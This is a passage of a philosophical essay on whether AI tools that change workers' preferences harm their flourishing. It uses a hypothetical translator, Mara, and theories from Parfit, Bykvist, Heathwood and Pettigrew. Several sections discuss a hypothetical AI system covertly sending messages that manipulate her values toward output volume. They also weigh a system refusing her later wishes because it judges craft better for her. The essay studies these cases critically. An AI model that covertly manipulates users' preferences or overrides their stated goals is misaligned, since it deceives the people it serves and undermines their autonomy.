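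People sometimes keep practising a skill after machines have surpassed them at it. Satellite navigation is easier than a map and compass, but the council estimates that a few tens of thousands of people still compete at orienteering. Chess players still enjoy a hard-won game, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades. These people find achievement in the activity itself. But orienteers are a tiny share of the people who once had to find their own way, and when a skill becomes a hobby, its good survives mainly for those with the time and inclination to pursue it.

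Work also differs from sport because part of its point is to be useful. If a machine translates a hospital leaflet more clearly than Mara can, she could still do it by hand for the satisfaction, but patients would get a worse leaflet. The argument from achievement gives her no claim to that job. The argument is stronger for a novel, where her interpretation may be part of what readers want. It also gives the agency a reason to look for other demanding work for her, which output figures alone would not.

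The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, argues that worries about deskilling are really about losing capacities that people still need. If so, there is little to worry about when a machine makes a skill unnecessary. But carlolc acknowledges that people also value skill for the independence, pleasure and connection to a craft that it gives them. Perfectionists can build their case on these reasons.

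AI can also make achievements possible. The council describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student who found mathematics inaccessible until ChatGPT wrote practice problems and solutions in a format her screen reader could read. She then passed her required courses. The tool removed an obstacle unrelated to mathematics, and she still did the mathematics herself. A system that searched glossaries for Mara would help in the same way, but one that wrote the sentences would take over the activity itself.

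### Instrumental benefits and intrinsic threats

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, generalise this contrast. They argue that many of AI's benefits are means to something else, while many of its threats concern things that are good in themselves. A person who tells an AI system to write a poem may get a better poem than she could write, but she misses the chance to develop patience and skill by trying. They also argue that people can't outsource reason, creativity, relationships, meaning or joy without giving up on flourishing.

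The contrast between instrumental and intrinsic benefits is a good reason to ask what a tool replaces, but it isn't enough to determine how much to use the tool. An instrumental benefit may matter more than an intrinsic one, as when robotic surgery saves a life and so makes every other good in it possible. Instrumental tools can also lead to understanding, as Simon's software did.

VanderWeele and Teubner define flourishing to include every part of how someone's life is going, including her community and surroundings. They suggest testing AI products in randomised trials with a 12-question survey that covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Such trials would be valuable, but the survey relies on self-reports, and Mara's score might rise in version B because she is content and perhaps better paid. They also propose that institutions could require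 people to master a task before using AI for it. This would help the agency's recruits learn to recognise a flat sentence, but it wouldn't stop them from losing interest later, as Mara did.

### Paternalism and disagreement

A perfectionist view about what makes Mara's life good doesn't settle what anyone may do to her. This answers the usual objection to perfectionism, that it invites paternalism. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022) describes political perfectionism as the further idea that the state may, or should, promote valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones. Someone could believe that Mara has lost something important and still think that neither the government nor her manager should intervene.

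Perfectionists also have their own reasons for restraint. If a manager forced Mara to spend ten minutes on each sentence, she would produce careful prose but lose much of the good, which came from caring about it. *Perfectionism*, a later encyclopedia entry (Hurka, 2021), adds that a perfectionism which counts autonomy among the goods will favour liberty. Raz accordingly opposed coercing people for their own good, but he thought a government could support valuable options. For example, it might help fund a slow queue and leave translators free to ignore it.

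This fills a gap in the political liberals' position, since they want workers to have a range of good options but struggle to say which to preserve. However, taxpayers who care nothing for prose would help to pay for the queue, and officials might choose badly. Raz could answer that, without some support, there may be no careful work left for anyone to choose, but that doesn't show why translation should get the money before, say, choirs.

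People also disagree about what is good. Buddhist traditions treat flourishing as liberation from craving and misperception, so a Buddhist might see Mara's old attachment to rhythm as something to outgrow. Confucians would ask how well she fulfils her obligations to others. VanderWeele and Teubner reply that people in nearly all cultures value the six areas in their survey. That agreement gives grounds for objecting to a system that damages people's health or isolates them, but it is too general to settle version B, because two people who both value character can still disagree about commas.

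Tasioulas replies more convincingly that anyone who asks others to respect disagreement is already making an ethical claim and has to defend it like any other. Perfectionists who accept that many good lives can't be ranked also don't have to tell Mara which one to lead. They only have to show that some changes leave a life with less of value in it. They can show this fairly confidently for someone who has stopped learning or seeing her friends, but they should be much less confident about Mara.

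### Can users write their own idea of flourishing?

An AI system that promoted a mistaken idea of the good to millions of people could do much more damage than a single official or manager with the same idea. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, try to avoid this danger while building systems that help people flourish. Their group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who write in a personal capacity. They argue that work on AI safety sets a minimum standard by preventing harm but gives little guidance on what a good system would do beyond that. For example, a chatbot can pass every safety test and still flatter people.

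Perfectionists argue that existing AI systems aren't neutral. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help run a factory farm more efficiently, and that choice also involves a moral judgement. If every system promotes some values, it seems better to state them openly and let people change them.

Laukkonen and colleagues want a system to draw on several theories of the good life, including perfectionism, and to let each user or community choose the system's aims. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Independent organisations would sell or share layers of values that people could add to a basic model. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

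That example shows that the person who chooses the goals may not be the person the system shapes. The parent would choose the package that the child grows up with. At work, the agency would choose, and it could pick a package that encouraged "growth" and defined growth as volume. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that developers, companies and communities might all claim a say, but leave open how to divide authority between them.

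Suppose that Mara chooses for herself, and in January she tells the system to help her become a better stylist. The system still has to interpret this request, and according to the Cosmos Institute essay, it can meet such a request in a shallow way. For example, it may recommend more arthouse films to someone who wants to develop as a person, and she may not change at all. By December, Mara might ask for help with volume instead. If the system complies, it is back to satisfying preferences, as in version D. If it refuses because craft is better for her, it has imposed an idea of the good that she no longer holds.

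Laukkonen and colleagues don't fully escape this dilemma, and they admit that alignment offers no "view from nowhere". They want to base systems on values that allow for liberty and pluralism, which some cultures reject. This approach still commits the system to one idea of flourishing, but a fairly thin one that includes people's ability to revise it. Under this approach, the system could remind Mara of what she wrote in January, show her a page of her old work and then do as she asks. Raz would have good reason to approve, because the system would support her judgement without deciding for her.

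They also suggest judging a system by whether it helps people finish a task while learning to do it alone. The agency could test this by asking Mara to translate a page unaided every few months. This would show whether she had come to rely too heavily on the system, and nobody would have to decide what the best life is. It wouldn't show whether she still cared about the work.

### Two ways to erode flourishing

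When people worry that AI will erode the meaning of flourishing, they may mean that people will flourish less. Fewer people would do difficult things well or have friends who know them. They might be fully aware of the loss, like a translator who spends her days correcting a machine's drafts and misses her old job.

They may also mean that people will lose the concepts they would need to notice. At Mara's agency, "a good translation" might gradually come to mean one in which the system has flagged no errors. A recruit could then feel that a page was flat but have no way to say why. This wouldn't prove that her life was worse, since she might find plenty of demanding and worthwhile things to do outside work.

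The council worries about this loss too, warning that people may come to see the artificial as natural. It writes in *The New Atlantis* that future people will still be capable of flourishing, but asks what they will believe flourishing is. People already borrow terms such as "data dump" from computing, it notes, as if the mind were an inferior computer, and it predicts that people who rely heavily on ChatGPT will also let it define their well-being. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, similarly argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Figures of speech are weak evidence, though, since people once compared the brain to a telephone exchange without losing their ability to think.

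Losing the concept would make it harder to detect a loss of flourishing. If Mara rates her work at 8 out of 10 in both January and December, her work may be as good as before, or both her work and her standards may have declined. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking translators to rate the same pages in both months. If they gave a flat page 4 in January and 7 in December, their standards would have fallen.

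A change in standards can also be an improvement. Aristotle thought that slaves couldn't flourish, and later thinkers improved his account of flourishing by rejecting that claim. They understood what they were rejecting and could say why. Mara could reject the ideal of the careful stylist in the same way, because she once lived by it. A recruit who has only read the system's drafts can't do this, and if every recruit is like her, the profession moves closer to value lock-in. The agency could make this less likely at little expense by keeping its best old translations and giving new staff time to read them.

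## Welfarist responses

A welfarist would ask whose life those hours of reading improve. If the recruits enjoy them, or go on to write leaflets that patients understand, the agency has a good reason to pay for them. If the hours only preserve an old ideal of prose and make nobody better off, a welfarist sees no point in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that utilitarians think people ought to maximise total welfare. Other welfarists may care more about how it is shared. All of them count the welfare of clients who pay less for translations as well as Mara's, so a real loss to her might still be worth it.

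To say whether Mara has lost anything, a welfarist needs a theory of what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorts these theories into three kinds, based on happiness, the fulfilment of desires and a list of goods.

### Happiness and the experience machine

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If Mara's days in version B are more pleasant than before, she is better off, wherever her tastes came from. The same is true in version C as long as she never finds out about the messages. Version A might be the worst of the three for her, because she still cares about something she has little time for.

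The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of this theory. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, while they believed it was all real. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) asks readers to imagine being the last person alive, so that they would neglect nobody by entering the machine. Most people still recoil, mainly because they want to do things, not just seem to do them. A hedonist can reply that people are attached to the lives they already have and distrust strange machines. That may explain part of the reaction, but many people would also hate to learn that they had been in such a machine all along.

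Mara's translations in version B are real, so the example doesn't count directly against her new life. It is more relevant to version C, where she may falsely believe that she came to love volume on her own. For a hedonist, this false belief doesn't make her worse off if it never affects how she feels.

Parfit describes a subtler version, preference-hedonism, which ranks experiences by how much a person wants to be having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-hedonism implies that he was better off without them. Mara's ten minutes of struggle with a sentence could also be better for her than an easy afternoon, but only while she prefers the struggle.

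### Parfit's addictive drug

Desire theories hold that people's lives go better when they get what they want, whether or not they ever know it. The simplest version counts every desire, which Parfit thinks is a mistake. If he meets a sick stranger, hopes for her recovery and never hears that she recovered, her recovery doesn't make his life go better. He therefore considers a restricted version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. Under that theory, the messages in version C are bad for Mara in one respect if she wants not to be manipulated, even if she never discovers them.

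Parfit, however, objects to measuring welfare by adding up fulfilled desires. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an intense desire for another injection, and she will always have one to hand. Neither the desire nor the injection feels pleasant or painful. She would rather not be addicted and will always mildly regret it. If we add up her desires by strength, hundreds of satisfied cravings outweigh one mild regret, so the drug makes her life better, which Parfit finds implausible. By the same reasoning, Mara would be better off if a system gave her a fierce urge each morning to clear her queue and always supplied enough jobs.

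Parfit calls theories that add up desires in this way summative. He prefers global theories, which count only preferences about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, the addict's global preference is to be free of the drug, so the drug is bad for her. Global theories also explain what is wrong when a translator can't stop chasing her page count but wishes she had never started. They don't settle version B, because Mara's global preference changes too. She would have objected to the change in January but is glad of it in December.

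Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends measuring welfare by adding up desire satisfaction. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if someone strongly wants it while she is having it, so the injections in his drug case must be pleasant. They resemble a cup of coffee that someone craves and gets every morning, and it is hard to see the harm in that. This weakens the drug case considerably as an objection. It also leaves desire theories with less basis for objecting to an employer who can create a craving and supply what satisfies it.

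In a second example, about many small satisfactions, Parfit compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. Adding up the good in each life eventually favours the endless one, a conclusion he rejects. Heathwood replies that a life twice as long and 95% as good at each moment is clearly better, since it contains 1.9 times as much good. Repeating this step enough times makes the long, drab life better than the short, superb one. If Heathwood is right, enough trivial satisfactions from closing jobs could be worth more to Mara than translating a few novels beautifully.

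### Informed desires and authentic happiness

People sometimes want things only because they are misinformed. The economist John Harsanyi therefore counted only the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of herself would want her to want in her actual situation. Voorhoeve describes a similar proposal by Richard Arneson, who equates welfare with satisfying a person's ideally rational preferences about her own life.

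These theories help where a false belief has changed what Mara wants. If she stopped caring about rhythm because the system told her, falsely, that readers never notice it, her liking for plain drafts may not count. But she could learn everything about readers, prices and her own history and still not care about rhythm. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that what a fully informed person wants depends on the character she starts with. Mara in January and Mara in December could therefore disagree even if both were fully informed.

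It might help to tell January Mara and her later self how the other will feel. If January Mara wants careful work only for as long as she enjoys it, learning that she will soon stop enjoying it gives her a reason to let it go. But if her care for rhythm is an ideal, learning that she will lose it will only alarm her. Bykvist gives the example of someone who wants to be honest even in a future where she has become dishonest and no longer minds. A theorist could stipulate that ideal selves always agree because they want whatever is truly worth wanting. But then, as Bykvist notes, the answer depends entirely on what is worth wanting, and the preferences make no difference.

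The philosopher L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identified welfare with authentic happiness. Happiness is roughly satisfaction with one's life, and it is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. Sumner would distrust Mara's contentment in version C, because manipulation shaped the standards by which she judges her life. In version B, he would need to choose among the tests of whether a preference is her own, which disagree. If her happiness isn't authentic, her own judgment isn't enough to establish how her life is going, but her life might still be going well.

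Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that life-satisfaction theories are a form of global desire theory. If so, Sumner's account also faces the problem that Mara makes two different judgements of her life as a whole, both of which could be informed and sincere.

### Lists of goods

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated and enjoying what is in fact ugly. Version C is therefore bad for Mara in at least one way, even if she would laugh it off. Version B may be bad for her too, if she now takes pleasure in flat prose. Perfectionists say much the same, and list theorists have the same difficulty in defending the items on their list.

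Parfit ends with the composite view that a good life consists of worthwhile activities that a person strongly wants to be doing. On this view, neither knowledge without enjoyment nor enjoyment of something worthless has much value. A manager who forced December Mara to polish sentences would therefore do her little good, but her enthusiasm for volume would also be worth little if there were nothing worthwhile in her work.

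The composite view, on which well-being requires both doing something worthwhile and wanting to do it, is attractive but provides no general objection to preference shaping. If someone does worthwhile work without wanting to, a system that made her want to do it would supply the missing condition. An objective list theorist who objects has to count the manipulation as a harm in itself, large enough to outweigh the gain.

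### One life, two scores

Some invented numbers show how much depends on whose desires count. Consider two ways that the same ten working days could go:

- Unshaped Mara wants careful work with strength 10. She gets it on four days and works fast on the other six.
- Shaped Mara wants volume with strength 8. She works fast on all ten days, so she gets what she wants every day.

Suppose that each day on which a Mara gets what she wants adds the strength of the desire to her score. Each of them can also judge the other's ten days by her own standard:

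| Who judges | Unshaped life | Shaped life |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped Mara | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0 |
| Shaped Mara | 6 × 8 = 48 | 10 × 8 = 80 |

The shaped life scores 40 points lower than the unshaped life when judged by unshaped Mara's preference, and 32 points higher when judged by shaped Mara's. If each Mara judges only the life she leads, the shaped life scores 40 points higher. Subtracting points for unfulfilled desires, as Parfit's summative theories do, would change the totals but not which life scores higher in each comparison.

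The shaped life can score higher even if the desire it satisfies is weak. Mara can satisfy that desire every day, so any strength above 4 would raise her score above the old 40. An employer who wants satisfied staff can therefore succeed by making them mildly fond of whatever is plentiful, which may be much cheaper than giving them more of what they loved.

Mara's satisfaction afterwards doesn't show which life was better. Parfit imagines that he stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad he did, but he would have had no regrets about going to a party either. If gladness proved that a choice was best, each evening would have been better than the other. He suggests instead comparing how strongly he would have wanted each evening while living it.

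### Bykvist: judge each life from inside

Bykvist develops this idea with the example of a philosopher who could stay in academic life or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. Bykvist argues that there is no single standpoint from which to judge both lives, and that each possible self should judge only the life it leads.

This rule can conflict with what a person prefers in both lives. Suppose a woman would be indifferent to a quiet life if she led it and would like a busy life if she led that, but would rank the quiet life higher in either case. Her rankings imply that the quiet life is better for her, yet she would be indifferent to it, while the busy life would be good for her. Bykvist resolves the contradiction by rejecting the principle that a life she would rank higher either way must be better for her. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*,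 he had already applied the same idea to choices, concluding that how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she prudentially ought to do.

For Mara, this means comparing 80 with 40 and ignoring the other two numbers. Someone might object that an 8 for one self and a 10 for another aren't on the same scale. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Such comparisons are rough, but without them a welfarist could say very little about changing preferences.

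Bykvist's rule is therefore favourable to deliberate shaping. Mara's earlier objections don't count, and a system would benefit her whenever it made her want her life more than she would otherwise have wanted it. But he assumes that the preferences are rational, autonomous and authentic, which probably excludes the messages in version C. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and says he hasn't solved the problem of attitudes that conflict over time. That assumption holds in the ten-day example but not in version B, where what Mara wants changes during the year.

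Heathwood also thinks people should judge each life by the desires they would have in it. In his example, a billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to her, along with a "complacency pill" that would gradually make her want them and stop missing her old life. If she accepted, she would get far more of what she wanted. Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for her, but he wouldn't take the offer himself and doesn't think refusing it is irrational.

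*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* disagrees about a similar pill, which would raise a happy person's lifetime well-being but make her abandon her career and loved ones. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has. This matches how most people feel about their families. But judging by present desires fails as a general rule. In Heathwood's example, someone won't try an unfamiliar cuisine that he would love, and it would be odd to say that the dull meal he had instead was better for him because he hadn't yet acquired the taste.

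### Pettigrew: give every self a vote

In the book manuscript *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) compares a person to a company whose chief executive keeps changing. On this view, the current self should decide for the whole person, using a weighted average of the values that past, present and future selves would each assign to the life in question.

His main example is Aneri, who could become a conservation officer, which suits her now, or a police officer, which would suit her slightly better once the training had made her more conformist. Let *n* be the value that all her selves would place on conservation work, *m* the value that her past and present selves place on police work, and *k* the value that her future police self would place on it. With weights that add up to 1, she should join the police only if the weight on that future self exceeds:

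(*n* − *m*) / (*k* − *m*)

For Mara, *n* is 40, *m* is 0 and *k* is 80, so the threshold is 40/80, or one half. If her past, present and future selves each get a third of the weight, the shaped life scores about 27 and she should stay as she is.

But whoever shapes Mara's desires can change the result by making them stronger. If the system made her want volume with strength 13 instead of 8, the shaped life would score 130 for her future self and about 43 on average, which is more than 40. Pettigrew sees a similar danger in weighting all selves equally, which could oblige someone in an oppressive society to learn to value the oppression when she might have reduced it. He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones. If the shaped Mara's weight fell to 0.2, the shaped life would average only 26, even with a desire of strength 13.

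This safeguard may fail if the change is slow. Mara's December self is distant from her January self. But if she renewed her consent every month, each decision would concern a self who differed only slightly from the one deciding, and who might therefore get considerable weight.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. In version D, Mara could reasonably ask to love volume or choose not to ask. She could also give some weight to past selves, particularly if she still benefits from their sacrifices, such as years of training in style. Her meta-preferences wouldn't necessarily settle the question, because such preferences often change along with the ones they are about (Pettigrew 2021, *Autonomy for Changing Selves*).

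Deciding for oneself is different from shaping someone else. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, criticises the test that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off for it afterwards. Sunstein (2024) also recognises that it is unclear whether judgements before or after the nudge should count. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though it served an end he didn't have at the time. Mara's approval in December has the same defect. Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after won't fix the test either, and replaces it with his weighted average.

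### If she is better off, what is the complaint?

Suppose version B has made Mara better off according to every theory above. She enjoys her days more and gets what she wants, and she would still want it if she were fully informed. She has found demanding work training apprentices, and nobody has deceived her. Clients pay less, and patients understand their leaflets. Restoring her old love of rhythm would then make her life worse without benefiting anyone else.

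The objection from Mara's January self doesn't obviously help the critic, since that self isn't trapped somewhere, suffering. If Mara had started out loving volume, few people would suggest using a year of scores to make her fussy, so the critic may just be favouring whichever preference came first. Leaving people's preferences alone can also harm them. A translator who goes on wanting work that nobody will buy may be frustrated for decades, when a painless change could have spared her that.

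One reply is that autonomy promotes welfare. People who choose for themselves usually know what suits them, can correct their mistakes and are harder to exploit. A system built for output would promote Mara's welfare only as a means of making her faster. These points make a strong practical case against version C and for monitoring version B closely. They also cast doubt on the assumption that she is better off, because the best evidence would be her own satisfaction, which the system may have altered. But the reply doesn't meet the challenge on its own terms, because anyone who valued autonomy only for its effects would have to welcome a system that reliably made people better off.

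Autonomy could instead be part of welfare. This fits the weight Tasioulas gives to taking an active part in valuable pursuits. The critic can then refuse to accept that Mara is better off until someone has counted the autonomy she lost. A desire theorist can count this loss only while she wants to govern her own life, and a system could shape that desire too. An objective list theorist can count it even after she stops caring about governing her own life.

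But if autonomy is one good among others, enough of the others can outweigh it. On the invented scale, Mara's shaped life scores 40 points higher than her unshaped one before counting the loss of autonomy, so the change is bad for her only if that loss lowers her welfare by more than 40 points. If the system made her 100 points better off in other ways, the loss would have to exceed 100. Some people will think this is right, since they would accept a little manipulation to escape a miserable life.

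Others will say that autonomy matters beyond welfare. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her even if she lives longer and is grateful afterwards. Similarly, Mara could be better off in version C and still have a complaint, because what to care about was hers to decide. Sovereignty in Enoch's sense can support this complaint, and Heathwood's view that someone may rationally refuse a better life is consistent with it. But accepting the complaint means giving up welfarism, since it allows that people should sometimes be left worse off even when nobody else gains.

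A welfarist can answer that the rule against operating without consent survives because surgeons who ignore it usually do harm, and that people feel outrage at violations because they live under a good rule. Examples can't easily test this answer, because in ordinary life respecting people's decisions mostly makes them better off. We can clearly separate the two only by stipulating that shaping people's preferences makes them better off, and people may find that hard to believe while they judge the case.

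Only the last of the three replies still holds if we assume that Mara is better off overall. It fits version C better than version B. If the agency foresaw the drift and could have asked her about it in January, she can complain that it didn't ask. If nobody could have foreseen the drift, it is much less clear that anyone took the decision away from her.
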